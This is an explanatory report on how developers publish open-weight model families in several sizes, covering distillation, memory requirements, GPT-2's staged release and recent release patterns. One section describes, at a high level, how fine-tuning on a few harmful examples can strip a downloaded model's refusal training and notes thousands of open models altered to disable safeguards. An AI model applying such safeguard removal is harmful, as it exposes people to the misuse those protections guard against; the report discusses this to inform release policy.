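# Releasing open-weight AI models in several sizes: distribution, safety testing and responsibility

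## What is a model family, and what does publishing its weights involve?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. Developers usually publish these models in families. The models in a family differ in size but share a name and a generation, and in most cases a design and much of their training data. For each size, the developer has to decide whether and when to publish it, and what to test beforehand. Nobody can take the weights back once they are published.

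A model's parameters, commonly called weights, are the numbers it computes with. A large language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this by applying a long series of multiplications and additions to the text so far, with the parameters as constants. During training, the developer's software adjusts the parameters over trillions of tokens of example text until the predictions are good.

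Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and change it, because the weights hold what it has learned. Rebuilding the model from scratch requires the training data and code, which many developers don't release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" for most of the models that companies advertise as open.

A model's size is its number of parameters, which developers often put in the name. An 8B model has about eight billion. Developers release families because users have different budgets and hardware, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026). Larger models tend to perform better but cost more to run, so a range of sizes lets each user choose a compromise. A family can also include several versions of each size. Ministral 3, from the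 French company Mistral, has three sizes (3B, 8B and 14B), each with a base model, a model tuned to follow instructions and a model tuned to reason at length, which makes nine sets of weights.

### How developers make the smaller members

The most direct way to make a model family is to train each size separately on the same data. OpenAI's gpt-oss family, released in August 2025, has two models, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one text dataset for both. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre processors. The smaller model took a little over a tenth as many.

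Distillation reduces the amount of text needed to train a small model. The small model, called the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student gets more information from each token. Panferov and colleagues ran about 1.7 trillion tokens through Apertus 8B, an existing open model, and stored the 256 most likely next tokens at each position with their probabilities, which took about 1.5 petabytes. They used these records to train students of 0.5B, 1.5B and 4B parameters. Training minimized a weighted sum of two errors, with 90% of the weight on the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's (the KL divergence) and 10% on the usual penalty for giving the true next token a low probability.

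According to the paper's compute table, running the teacher once and training all three students took 4.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP), just under 12% of the 3.7 × 10²³ that the 8B model took. (The paper's text gives 2.4 × 10²², which does not match the table.) The students are weaker than the teacher, but not by a huge margin. Over six benchmarks, the 8B model averages 65.0, and the students average 61.5, 56.7 and 51.8, from largest to smallest.

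Pruning makes a smaller model by removing some of the larger model's weights. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned a 24B model, Mistral Small 3.1, to 14B by removing the layers that least amplified the signal passing through them and narrowing the rest. Because these cuts damage the model, Mistral then trained it further by distillation, with the 24B model as teacher. It pruned the result to 8B, distilled again, and repeated both steps to reach 3B. The models needed between 1 and 3 trillion training tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.

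According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta also combined pruning with distillation to make the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 from Llama 3.1, and Google trained the 2B and 9B models of Gemma 2 on a larger teacher model's predictions. A family name therefore doesn't reliably show which model another was derived from. The Ministral 3 models, for example, were derived from a model outside their family.

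The smaller models also lose ability unevenly. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the 24B parent scores 79.3 and its three base-model descendants score 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2. On the MATH benchmark, the descendants score 67.6, 62.6 and 60.1, all higher than the parent's 55.8.

### Why size decides who can run a model

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in memory, normally the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). A short formula gives the amount:

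memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a billion parameters take up 2 GB. Quantization, which means storing parameters in fewer bits, saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. It doesn't change the number of parameters.

OpenAI quantized most of gpt-oss before releasing it. Its model card has 116.83 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b and 20.91 billion for gpt-oss-20b, and 4.25 bits for each quantized weight: four for the number itself, and a quarter-bit for its share of a scaling factor that a group of weights has in common. With 4.25 bits for everything, the formula gives

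- gpt-oss-120b: 116.83 billion × 4.25 / 8 = 62.1 GB
- gpt-oss-20b: 20.91 billion × 4.25 / 8 = 11.1 GB

The actual files, called checkpoints, are a little bigger. OpenAI lists them at 60.8 and 12.8 GiB (1 GiB is 2³⁰ bytes), or 65.3 and 13.7 GB. The formula underestimates their size because OpenAI quantized only part of each model. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, explain that attention and other layers stay at 16 bits. If we count two bytes for each parameter in those layers, the estimate matches the file size almost exactly.

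| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.83 billion | 20.91 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.13 billion | 3.61 billion |
| Formula, 16 bits throughout | 233.7 GB | 41.8 GB |
| Formula, 4.25 bits throughout | 62.1 GB | 11.1 GB |
| Formula, 4.25 bits for quantized layers and 16 for the rest | 65.2 GB | 13.8 GB |
| Checkpoint size | 65.3 GB | 13.7 GB |
| Memory that OpenAI names | 80 GB | 16 GB |

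OpenAI states that the larger model fits on a single 80 GB GPU and that the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 GB. After the weights are loaded, that leaves about 15 GB for the larger model and only about 2 GB for the smaller one, which the computer needs for intermediate results and for its record of the text so far. Without quantization, the larger model would need at least three such GPUs, and the smaller one would need more than 32 GB.

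So one member of this family suits a well-equipped laptop and the other a data-centre GPU. Larger models need far more memory than a single GPU has. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Even at four bits each, they would take 1,200 GB, the whole memory of fifteen 80 GB GPUs. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) pointed out that not everyone who is allowed to download a model has the means to run it. The obstacle is mostly money, though, since people can run published weights on rented cloud computers.

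Speed depends on the number of active parameters, the ones used to produce a given token. Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, in which most parameters sit in blocks of sub-networks called experts. Each block has 128 experts in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts in a block, and the model uses only the four with the highest scores. The larger model has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller but only 1.4 times the active ones, so it does only somewhat more arithmetic per token.

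Memory use does not fall in the same way, because the router may pick other experts for the next token and the computer has to keep all of them ready. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, describes a more extreme case, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active. Its files take up 807 GB. At 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives 794 GB using the total count but only 34 GB using the active count. In "dense" models, such as the Apertus and Ministral 3 models, every parameter is active, so the two counts are the same.

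### What changes when the weights are public

A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through an API, an interface to which customers' programs send requests. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor use after launch, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. It can't do any of these things with a copy that somebody has downloaded.

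The most obvious thing a developer loses by publishing weights is the ability to withdraw the model. If it deletes the published files, people who have already downloaded them can still use them and pass them on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats open-weight releases as irreversible.

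The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. An API provider can ask its customers who they are and watch for misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that open weights generally have no central point from which anyone could do this.

Publishing a model's weights affects its safeguards most. Filters that screen requests and answers run on the developer's servers, and a downloaded copy works without them. The copy does keep the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning (further training) on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that attackers could do this to its models and that it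 would then be unable to add protections or revoke access, so it tried such fine-tuning itself before release. A developer can publish a corrected version, but only the users who choose to install it benefit.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms. They cite the alleged military use of Meta's models in China despite an explicit ban.

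Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override a hosted model's guardrails when the provider lets them fine-tune it through an API. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access, easier customization, the ability to run them locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and its inability to monitor use. Much of what worries safety researchers is also what users want. For example, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines needs to run the model locally, and has good reason to like the lack of monitoring.

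### Release by size and release by access

The developer of a model family makes this one-way decision separately for each size. In a simultaneous release, it publishes the weights of all sizes on the same day, as OpenAI did with the two gpt-oss models. In a staged release by size, it publishes the smaller sizes first and the larger ones after a review. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

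In a selective release by size, the developer publishes the weights of some sizes and offers the others only through its own service. For more than a year from January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba offered its most capable models, the Max line, only through its API and chat app and released weights only for smaller ones such as Qwen3.6-27B. It ended this practice in 2026 with Qwen3.8-Max. An outsider may find it hard to tell a selective release from an unfinished staged one, in which the developer intends to publish the remaining weights later, because in both cases the small model is public and the large one is not.

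Staged access, by contrast, concerns a single model. The developer widens access step by step, for instance from vetted testers to a monitored API and then to public weights. Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first. Mistral followed a similar order with its one-trillion-parameter Large 4. It opened an API preview in early October 2026 and scheduled the weights for release three weeks later, according to Stanciuc's *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026). Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported that the company had published them by the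 end of the month, after further training.

"Staged release" can mean two different procedures. Solaiman uses "gradual/staged release" for both GPT-2's four sizes and the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer, Stability AI, first offered a hosted version and planned to release the weights afterwards. Releasing a model family one size at a time gives the public weights from the first day, but what the developer learns from their use is about a smaller model than the one still to come. If the developer instead stages access to a single model, early users try the same model it intends to publish. It can still shut them out unless the weights leak, as Stable Diffusion's did 12 days after the hosted release.

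## What did OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in four sizes show?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. The model wrote unusually coherent text for its time, though not reliably. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, could do badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

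OpenAI at first released only the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the largest model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model.

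| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 8% | A paper on the method and code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 23% | Text samples from all four sizes and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774M | 50% | A technical report and a model-sharing agreement that others could reuse |
| November | 1.5B | 100% | A trained detector for GPT-2's text |

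(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117M, 345M and 762M. These are the same models under older parameter counts.)

### Why OpenAI went step by step

OpenAI justified releasing the 355M model in May by saying that it was riskier than the model already public but much less risky than the full one, and that many groups could already train something as good. It had considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much work a person still had to do, how soon others would publish equivalents, and how much demand there was for good uses. It did not explain how it weighed these factors, and it admitted it was unsure about some of them.

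People inside OpenAI had other motives for holding the model back. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee under the pseudonym Cameron. Colleagues had told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron also described the decision as partly symbolic, since OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to withholding work before they built something more dangerous. OpenAI also expected competition and wanted to shape the discussion first. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications of a related design.

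Between releases, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger models under a licence that barred them from sharing the models or using them outside the agreed project. OpenAI named four partners in August. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors of machine-written text still work after someone fine-tunes the model on a particular kind of text. OpenAI also monitored online forums for misuse and built its own detectors.

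Everyone else had to wait for the public releases. Shevlane reports that many AI researchers resented this, because they saw studying such a model as their job.

### What the partners measured at each size

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell first compared GPT-2 with real journalism. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples from the model's output, as the staff of a disinformation campaign would. In the post releasing the 774M model, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

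For the last step, Cornell compared the sizes with each other. The researchers surveyed people who rated the credibility of text from three of the models, and OpenAI reported these scores out of 10:

- 355M: 6.07
- 774M: 6.72
- 1.5B: 6.91

Each model has about twice as many parameters as the one before it. The first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish the full model. Anyone could already download the 774M model, so the decision in November depended on how much more convincing the full model's text would be. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

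The argument is reasonable, but releasing the models in stages made it easier to make. The credibility gap between the 355M and 1.5B models is 0.84 points, and OpenAI had to defend only the last 0.19 because it had already published the model in between. The announcement also gives no sample size or margin of error. Credibility is only part of the risk. A propagandist would also care how many attempts it takes to get a usable article and how well the model stays on message, and a larger model could help with both even if readers find the finished articles about equally credible.

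The detection results were less reassuring, because OpenAI's simple detector told GPT-2's text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but 74% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger detector, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, caught about 95% of the largest model's text.

OpenAI did not consider 95% accuracy good enough for a detector to work alone. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human-written. In August OpenAI had said that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about one flagged post in eleven would be human-written.

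A detector trained on a larger model's text also worked on text from smaller models, but one trained on a smaller model's text did worse on text from larger ones. This complicates staged release by size, because the public gets the small models first in order to prepare, and detectors built on them work less well on the larger model released later. OpenAI had partly dealt with this in May by publishing around 250,000 text samples for each model and sampling setting, including the 1.5B model it was still withholding. But accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method, meaning how the program picks each word from the model's probabilities, and people with only the samples couldn't try new methods.

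The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI accepted this as proof that people could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse, but still released the full model.

### What monitoring could and couldn't find

OpenAI sorted potential malicious actors into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill and few resources, some of them merely curious. The middle tier consisted of people with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state.

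By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for misuse and no cases of it. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Watching forums is a sensible way to learn about the lower two tiers, whose members often discuss their plans in public. State-backed groups don't, so a lack of forum posts is almost no evidence about them. Withholding a model would also hinder these groups least, since they could afford to train their own.

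### Replication

The most common objection in 2019 was that others would rebuild GPT-2. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could, and claimed only that withholding the weights would initially limit how many did and allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. It later accepted that secrecy no longer worked once the method and the small model were public.

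Shevlane recounts that in June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used what he estimated was $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him for free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and explained the risks in more detail than the company had in public, but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future AI systems, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers needed to get into the habit of taking their time. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private, though it turned out to be much weaker than the original.

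In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a 1.5B model that generally scored between OpenAI's two largest models on standard tests of word prediction. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and thought a patient person could do the same for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce released a 1.6B model that users could steer more easily, for example towards the style of a conspiracy forum.

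Other companies delayed or limited their own releases. Hugging Face, which built chatbots at the time, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI overestimated the danger but followed its schedule out of respect. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press.

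Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something like the full model. OpenAI could not have produced this delay alone. It depended on several groups that could have ended it but chose not to, and it took only a couple of students to end it. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish its own.

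### Do defenders need the largest model?

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, objected that withholding the model hurt the people trying to protect against it. His team had built Grover, a model much like GPT-2, trained it on news articles so that it would write fake ones, and then turned it into a detector. Given a moderate amount of training data, the detector made from Grover recognized Grover's articles with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73%.

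In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers argued that security researchers prepare for attacks by studying the strongest attack they can build, which for fake news means the strongest generator. With some further training, the same weights also make the best detector. He thought withholding them wouldn't stop a serious adversary, because the largest Grover model cost only $35,000 to train and such an adversary would rather build something bigger. He also doubted that the models of 2019 could do much damage yet, because they were poor at writing articles of several paragraphs and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message.

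He also considered a compromise in which researchers could query a model without seeing its weights. He expected this either to fail to prevent misuse or to hinder research on defences.

OpenAI found that detectors are more accurate when trained on text from larger models, which supports Zellers's main point that defenders need something from the largest model. The published samples might be enough for ordinary detection research, but weights are necessary for turning the generator into a detector, trying new sampling methods, and finding out what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning.

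None of this requires releasing the weights to everyone, and at first Zellers didn't. He posted the smaller Grover models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams who applied. He acknowledged that the vetting took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules by itself. The vetting also wasn't very secure; Shevlane learned that Zellers checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. So the disagreement with OpenAI was largely about how many researchers should get access, and how fast. OpenAI named four partner institutions, while Zellers wanted any researcher with a plausible name and address to have the model. In September he released the largest Grover to everyone, arguing that similar models were already public.

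### The charge of exaggeration

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that critics had dismissed OpenAI's decision as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had co-developed Grover, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

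Shevlane thinks OpenAI could hardly have avoided this. To justify holding a model back, a laboratory has to argue that the model can do something new, and other researchers hear that as a claim to credit for a breakthrough. The attention also made GPT-2 more attractive to copy, according to Leahy, who told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into a myth.

OpenAI's wording was milder than its reputation suggests. The February announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which Zellers put in quotation marks. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

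Replying to critics, Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that if none existed they had to create some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that releasing GPT-2 in stages had not been very useful because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

### What one case can show

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months. Delaying the larger models may have prevented misuse, but GPT-2 may also have been not capable enough to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it where OpenAI couldn't see. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know what happens when a developer releases all sizes of a comparable model at once.

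The Brown students provided a rough version of that test. From late August anyone could download a near-equivalent of the full model, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. Ten weeks is a short time, and misuse by well-funded groups could have gone unnoticed. Still, this suggests that the model's weakness explains the lack of observed misuse better than OpenAI's restraint does, as Zellers would have predicted.

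The case is even weaker evidence on whether a review between steps can stop a release. OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model could change its plans for the full one. Neither did, so the review never blocked a release. By the last step, OpenAI had partly stopped treating the staged process as a safety measure. It acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

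Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looking back on the decision. Clark said that when people understand the technology well, the risks they forecast do eventually arrive, but that they have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison added that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20.

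## Which sizes do developers publish today, in what order, and why?

Some developers now publish every size on the same day. Others publish the largest first and add smaller ones over the following weeks, and some keep the largest for their own customers. Few have repeated what OpenAI did with GPT-2, which was to publish a finished family from the smallest size to the largest. Meta tried several approaches between 2022 and 2025.

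### From OPT to Llama 4

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It let anyone download the sizes up to 66B for non-commercial research, but gave the 175B model only to researchers who applied. Meta said it wanted more people to be able to study large language models, and it restricted their use to prevent misuse. The restriction mattered less after February 2023, when Meta's first Llama models did better than the 175B model with at most 65 billion parameters.

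Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in 7B, 13B and 70B sizes. It had also trained a 34B model and published its test results, but it delayed the weights because it hadn't had time to red-team the model enough. (Red-teamers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix it.) This safety delay had little to do with size, since the 70B model came out on schedule. Meta never released the general-purpose 34B model. But a month after the Llama 2 release, it published Code Llama, a family of programming models, and it made the 34B version by training Llama 2 34B further on code.

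Meta released Llama 3 in 8B and 70B sizes in April 2024. Meta said then that it was still training a model with more than 400 billion parameters, so that model came out later, on 23 July, as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes the safety tests Meta ran before releasing it. Meta checked whether the model would help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons more than the internet does, and whether it would help with hacking or with deceptive emails written for a particular victim. Meta detected no meaningful uplift.

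In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, Meta called Behemoth its most powerful model yet and intended it as a teacher for the new models. Meta never published Behemoth's weights. A year later the company started a new family, Muse, with a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama.

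### Eleven recent families

The sizes in this table are total parameters.

| Family (developer) | Weights published, in order | Kept closed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B; August 2025: 270M | – | Simultaneous, with a later addition |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025: Scout (109B), Maverick (400B) | Behemoth | Selective in effect |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025: eight sizes from 0.6B to 235B | Max (1T) | Selective |
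| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025: 21B, 117B | – | Simultaneous |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | December 2025: 3B, 8B, 14B | – | Simultaneous |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026: 397B, then 27B, 35B and 122B; afterwards 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | Omni, a multimodal version | Largest first |
| Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | From April 2026: 35B, 27B | Plus | Selective |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026: 975B; later Inkling-Small (276B) | – | Largest first |
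| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | Summer 2026: Max (2.4T), 27B, Flash-Next (125B) | – | Mixed, with the flagship open |
| Muse (Meta) | August 2026: Glimmer (30B); October 2026: Spark Open (816B) | Wonder | Smaller first, strongest closed |
| Qwen4 (Alibaba) | December 2026: 35B | Max (2.4T) | Selective |

Most of these models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss, Mistral for Ministral 3, Thinking Machines for Inkling, Meta for Muse Glimmer, and Alibaba for Qwen3.5 and the small Qwen4 model. Google wrote its own terms for Gemma 3, as Meta did for Llama 4, and both sets of terms list forbidden uses.

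Meta's Muse models come closest to a staged release by size. Meta published the 30B Glimmer on 10 August 2026 and the much larger Spark Open on 15 October, after more safety training and a check against its release criteria. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) notes that Meta still offers its stronger Muse Wonder models only through its API.

Alibaba and Thinking Machines reversed GPT-2's order by releasing their larger models first. Alibaba opened the Qwen3.5 series with the 397B model in mid-February 2026 and then added three middle sizes, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*. It released the four smallest later. Thinking Machines published the 975B Inkling in July while only previewing the smaller model.

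Distillation gives developers one practical reason to start with the largest model, because that model has to exist before smaller ones can be trained on its outputs. Meta trained Glimmer on the outputs of Muse Spark, according to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, and it had been selling access to Spark for months by then. To publish the distilled models first, a developer has to hold the large one back. Starting with the largest also puts the best test scores in the first headlines, which may be part of the appeal, though that is a guess.

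The pattern also depends on what a developer counts as a family. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss but did not release GPT-5's weights. Google also keeps its Gemini models closed and gives its open models another name. Alibaba and Meta use the same name for open and closed models. If we compare companies instead of families, all four are selective about which models they release openly.

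### Reaching different machines

Developers readily explain why they make small models, nearly always citing hardware or cost. Binyuan Hui, who works on Qwen, described the 0.8B and 2B versions of Qwen3.5 as small and fast enough for edge devices (phones and other equipment outside a data centre). He recommended the 4B version as a base for lightweight agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). Techzine's *Thinking Machines Lab releases Inkling, an open-weights model* lists the advantages of Inkling-Small as lower cost and faster responses. Meta designed Glimmer for local use, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) suggests it for coding, document analysis and other work where privacy matters.

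Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B for the same market. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment and coding, and ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* adds that a quantized version runs on a single graphics card.

Meta advertises even Spark Open as a model that people can run themselves. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that it runs on two linked Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. The model's 816 billion parameters take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits each, which is more than the 1,024 GB available, but they fit at eight bits each, when they take up 816 GB. So the owner needs two computers with the maximum memory and a quantized copy of the model.

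These are believable reasons for making and publishing small sizes, but they don't explain why a developer would withhold a large one. Users without the hardware for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model can ignore the download, and cloud companies can run the model for them.

### Earning from the flagship

Competition from cloud companies is a large part of the commercial argument for keeping a flagship model closed. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell access to the model without having paid to train it, and a developer that relies on API fees would have to compete with all of them on price. Mint lists seven services that offered Spark Open through their own APIs, including Groq and Together AI.

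Developers can also collect training data from the models they host. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in August, it offered a cheaper tier to customers who let it train future models on their prompts and the answers. DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports that the standard tier costs 12.5 times as much for input and 21.25 times as much for output. Meta apparently values this data highly, and it gets none from copies that people run on their own machines.

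Rivals can also use an open model's outputs to train their own models. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Competitors can collect outputs through an API too, but the API provider can try to stop them.

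Alibaba is the clearest case of selective release, and commentators have mostly given financial reasons for it. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how Alibaba launched three closed models, including Qwen3.6-Plus, within three days around the start of April 2026. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paid access. Jordamøn links this to the company's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which would require growth of more than 40% a year.

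Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described models on users' own devices and models in the cloud as complementary, because developers who run a small Qwen model locally also need cloud computing for their finished products. If he is right, the small open models bring in customers and the large one earns money from them. The "developer-friendly sizes" policy and Wu's account of the two markets are stated reasons, whereas Jordamøn inferred, reasonably, that revenue targets drove the closures.

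Alibaba's video models give the inference some support. Jordamøn reports that the company published the weights of WAN 2.1 and 2.2 but offered versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only as paid services. Alibaba closed the newer versions regardless of size, which looks more like a change in what it sells than a judgement about how large a model the public should have.

Revenue does not fully explain why Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in the summer of 2026. Alibaba had announced its cloud target months earlier, so something else must have outweighed it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points to competition: while Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading the open-weight field. Alibaba previewed its model and promised the weights on 19 July, only days after Moonshot had unveiled the slightly larger Kimi K3 (The Indian Express, *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max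 days after Kimi K3*, 2026). That timing fits a company trying to win back developers, though Alibaba did not say that this was its reason.

Alibaba then closed its flagship again, launching Qwen4-Max in November without open weights. This was a return to its usual practice, since Qwen3.8-Max had been the only open Max model. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, instead presents the launch as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba said in its press release that smaller open models would follow soon, but gave no sizes or date. ITHome reported the first of them, the 35B model, 18 days later. Mint's own interpretation, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, is that this arrangement lets Alibaba keep both its flagship and its open-source platform.

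Keeping the largest size closed may not protect its lead for long. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max as a closed model in September 2025. Five months later it published an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, which it said performed about as well with far fewer parameters. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight model race is far from* reports the company's claim that the open model was up to 19 times as fast on long inputs. In this case, selective release worked much like a five-month delay, because customers could then download roughly what Alibaba had been selling.

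### Why some companies open their largest model

Thinking Machines makes its money differently and published its largest model, Inkling, first. It sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on its computers. Willison quotes the company saying that Inkling is not the strongest model available but is a good base for customization, partly because people can fine-tune it on Tinker. The more people want to adapt Inkling, the more potential customers Tinker has, so releasing the model openly helps sell the paid service. Other companies can fine-tune Inkling too, but Thinking Machines must expect to win enough of that business.

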